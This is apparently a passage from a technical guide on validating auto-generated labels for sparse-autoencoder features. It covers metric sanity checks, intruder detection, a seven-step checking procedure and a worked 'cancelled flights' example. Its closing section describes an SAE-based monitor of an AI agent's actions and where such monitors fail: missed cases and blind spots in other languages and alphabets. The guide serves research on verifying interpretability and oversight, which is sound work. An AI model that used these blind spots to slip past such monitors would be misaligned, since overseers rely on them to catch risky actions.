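Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 measures. One is the doubling test described earlier, which imitates a label that is too broad. The other randomly removes half of the inputs that count as fitting the correct label, which imitates a label that is too narrow. A good measure should fall noticeably in each test, and the table gives the percentage of neurons and similar units for which it did.

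| Measure | Label made too narrow | Label made too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 |

Only five measures passed: ordinary correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do either). The other measures failed mostly on rare features. In simulations with units active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the broad label.

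F1 is the easiest of the five to calculate from yes-or-no answers. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the earlier "stop" example, balanced accuracy ranked the broad label above the narrow one, but F1 is higher for the narrow label (0.75) than for the broad one (0.18). The precision used in F1 has to be measured on ordinary text. If the researcher calculates F1 on a test in which half the passages are active, F1 will also fail to show that a label is too broad.

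Plain accuracy took the fewest samples to estimate in Yan and colleagues' simulations, but it fails both sanity checks. When a feature is nearly always inactive, accuracy is easy to estimate because it barely depends on the description.

### Is the description bad, or is there no pattern to describe?

A low score may mean that the interpreter missed the pattern or that the feature has none. Puri and colleagues' four measures help to separate these cases. Clarity uses text written from the description, responsiveness and purity use natural text, and faithfulness uses the model's output. Puri and colleagues give examples of how to read the first three together:

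| Scores | Likely problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is too vague, but the feature has a clear pattern | "belt", for "under someone's belt" |
| Lower clarity and purity | The feature also responds to many unrelated words | a feature that responds strongly to "each" |
| Low purity, though the description names the main concept | The feature has several meanings | feature 7657 |
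| Low responsiveness and purity | The description is far too broad | feature 10647 |

Many SAE features in the study followed the "belt" pattern, so better descriptions should be possible for them. Faithfulness is less useful for this diagnosis because a low value is normal even when a description fits the input well. It averaged about 0.17 for SAE features and 0.01 for single neurons.

Low purity can occur because a feature has several meanings, or because it has only one meaning and a label such as "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow for it. A test that doesn't use the description helps distinguish these cases.

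*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) adapts a test called *intruder detection*. A person or a language model sees five short passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. The software marks the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the fifth. The reader then has to pick out the fifth passage, and random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

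The researchers served as the human readers. They averaged 64% on 105 features of a small language model, and 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. If readers can find the intruder but a description scores badly, the feature needs a new description. If readers also fail to find it, a stronger interpreter working from the same kind of passages is unlikely to help.

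The test has two limits. The intruder is usually about something else, so finding it doesn't require knowing exactly where the pattern stops. The test also uses passages of only 32 tokens, like the standard prompt, so features with distant triggers and output features can still look patternless.

Language models can do the reading. The table gives the correlation between their scores and the human ones on 56 features.

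| Reader | Type | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | closed | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | open-weight | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open-weight | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open-weight | 0.52 |

With so few features, the differences between the first four could easily be due to chance. The small Llama isn't suitable, because it found the intruder only 27% of the time. A version of the test that takes less compute uses a small embedding model to measure how close together a feature's passages are. After special training of the embedding model, the test's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.78.

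These results also support fuzzing, whose scores correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.77, compared with 0.48 for detection. Some of that advantage may come from the format, because fuzzing and intruder detection both mark tokens and detection doesn't.

### Seven checks in order

Researchers should start with the checks that need the fewest resources, because a description that fails one needs rewriting before they run the rest. After rewriting it, they should start the checks again with passages they didn't use in the rewrite.

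1. **Held-out text.** Test the description on passages the interpreter didn't see, with weak activations included.
2. **Random baseline.** Score another feature's description on the same passages. If it does nearly as well, the test is faulty or too easy.
3. **Hard negatives.** Add inactive passages that resemble the active ones, and estimate precision and F1 for ordinary text.
4. **A second sample.** Draw new activating examples, have the interpreter describe the feature again, and test both descriptions on new passages. If possible, include a second corpus.
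5. **A scorer from another model family.** Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns. Scorers from one family, such as the two GPT-5 models in *C²R*, may make the same mistakes.
6. **Human reading.** Have a person read a random subset of the descriptions beside active and inactive passages. If none of 50 is bad, up to about 6% of the whole set still could be.
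7. **A causal test.** If the description will guide a change to the model, or support a claim about why the model does something, strengthen and suppress the feature and compare the effect with that of a random direction.

Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and the interpreter labels it "cancelled travel". On held-out text, the scorer accepts 84 of 100 active passages and none of 100 random inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.92. Another feature's description scores 0.51 on the same passages. The label therefore passes the first two checks.

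For the third check, the researcher collects 100 inactive passages that mention a cancellation. The scorer accepts 30 of them, mostly about trains and ferries, so the researcher changes the label to "cancelled flights" and tests it on new passages. Inactive passages that mention a cancellation make up 0.4% of all inactive text, and the researcher searches the corpus and finds that almost nothing outside this group fits either label.

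| | "Cancelled travel" | "Cancelled flights" |
|---|---|---|
| Active passages accepted | 84 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Random inactive passages accepted | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Hard negatives accepted | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Balanced accuracy without hard negatives | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Estimated precision on ordinary text | 41% | 80% |
| Estimated F1 on ordinary text | 0.55 | 0.81 |

The new label is much better, although balanced accuracy went down slightly. With only five hard negatives accepted, its true precision could still be anywhere from about 65% to 93%.

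In the second sample, the interpreter writes "flights called off", and the scorer accepts 79 of 100 new active passages for the "cancelled flights" label. The drop from 82 is well within the margin of error. A scorer from another model family accepts 77 of the original 100 active passages and 12 of the hard negatives, which would put precision at 62%. A person reads those 12 and finds that five are about cancelled flights. The first scorer accepted the same five, so the 80% estimate does not change.

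Finally, the researcher strengthens the feature while the model answers 50 neutral prompts. The model mentions a flight in 4 answers and apologises to a customer in 33. With a random direction of the same strength, it apologises once. The feature therefore needs two descriptions: "cancelled flights" for what activates it and "apologies to customers" for what it does.

The checks up to the second scorer take about 900 judgements. These would cost about two cents with GPT-6 Luna and $1.30 with GPT-6.2 Astra, at the token counts for detection and the late-2026 prices given earlier. A person's time costs far more, so the person reads only a subset, late in the process.

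### How much checking does each use need?

When labels are used for browsing a catalogue, running the first two checks on a random sample is enough. A visitor can look at the activating examples, so a wrong label usually wastes only a few minutes. A label so narrow that a search never finds the feature is a more serious problem, so coverage matters more here than specificity.

Someone choosing features to steer can use the same two checks to make a shortlist, but every feature on it needs the causal test. Hard negatives matter less here because the user will activate the feature regardless of the text. They still matter if the software steers only when the feature is already active, since false activations would then trigger steering.

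A safety claim needs all seven checks, and the causal check must test the cause the claim is about. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor that reads an AI agent's SAE features just before the agent acts and predicts whether the agent needs a tool and how risky the action is. A probe on the raw activations predicted better, but they kept the SAE features because a person can inspect the labelled features behind a warning. This makes the labels part of the evidence in an audit. When they removed the most important features from the monitor's input, its predictions changed. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that this shows what the monitor relies on, not what causes the agent to act. To show the cause, they would have to change the features inside the agent while it runs.

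A monitor can also miss relevant cases. If the "cancelled flights" feature were used as an alarm, a recall of 80% would mean that it missed one in five passages about cancelled flights. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm misses less than 1% of cases, a researcher needs to test it on about 300 relevant passages without a miss.

The passages used to check a label should include text unlike the corpus used to write it. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features of Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Every feature had been active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and nearly all had labels about meaning rather than spelling or language. The features failed to activate on the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, and nothing in the labels indicated this.

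Karne points out that selecting the features with English and Russian text exaggerates that gap. This choice doesn't affect a second comparison, between Serbian in the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. The features missed the Cyrillic text up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin text, although the words were identical. Labels from Claude Sonnet and the cheaper Gemini Flash Lite gave the same pattern, so a stronger interpreter didn't solve the problem. A feature labelled "violent content" could pass every check in English and still miss threats written in Serbian.

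A safety claim about the subject model also shouldn't depend on one training run of the SAE. Retraining the SAE from a different random start produces some of the same features and some new ones. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that reappear have higher detection scores and are about 4.5 times as likely as the others to have a perfect one. Labels about letters, capitals or punctuation are more common among the features that don't reappear. A feature missing from a second SAE may still have an accurate label, but the researcher has less reason to think that the subject model itself uses that feature.
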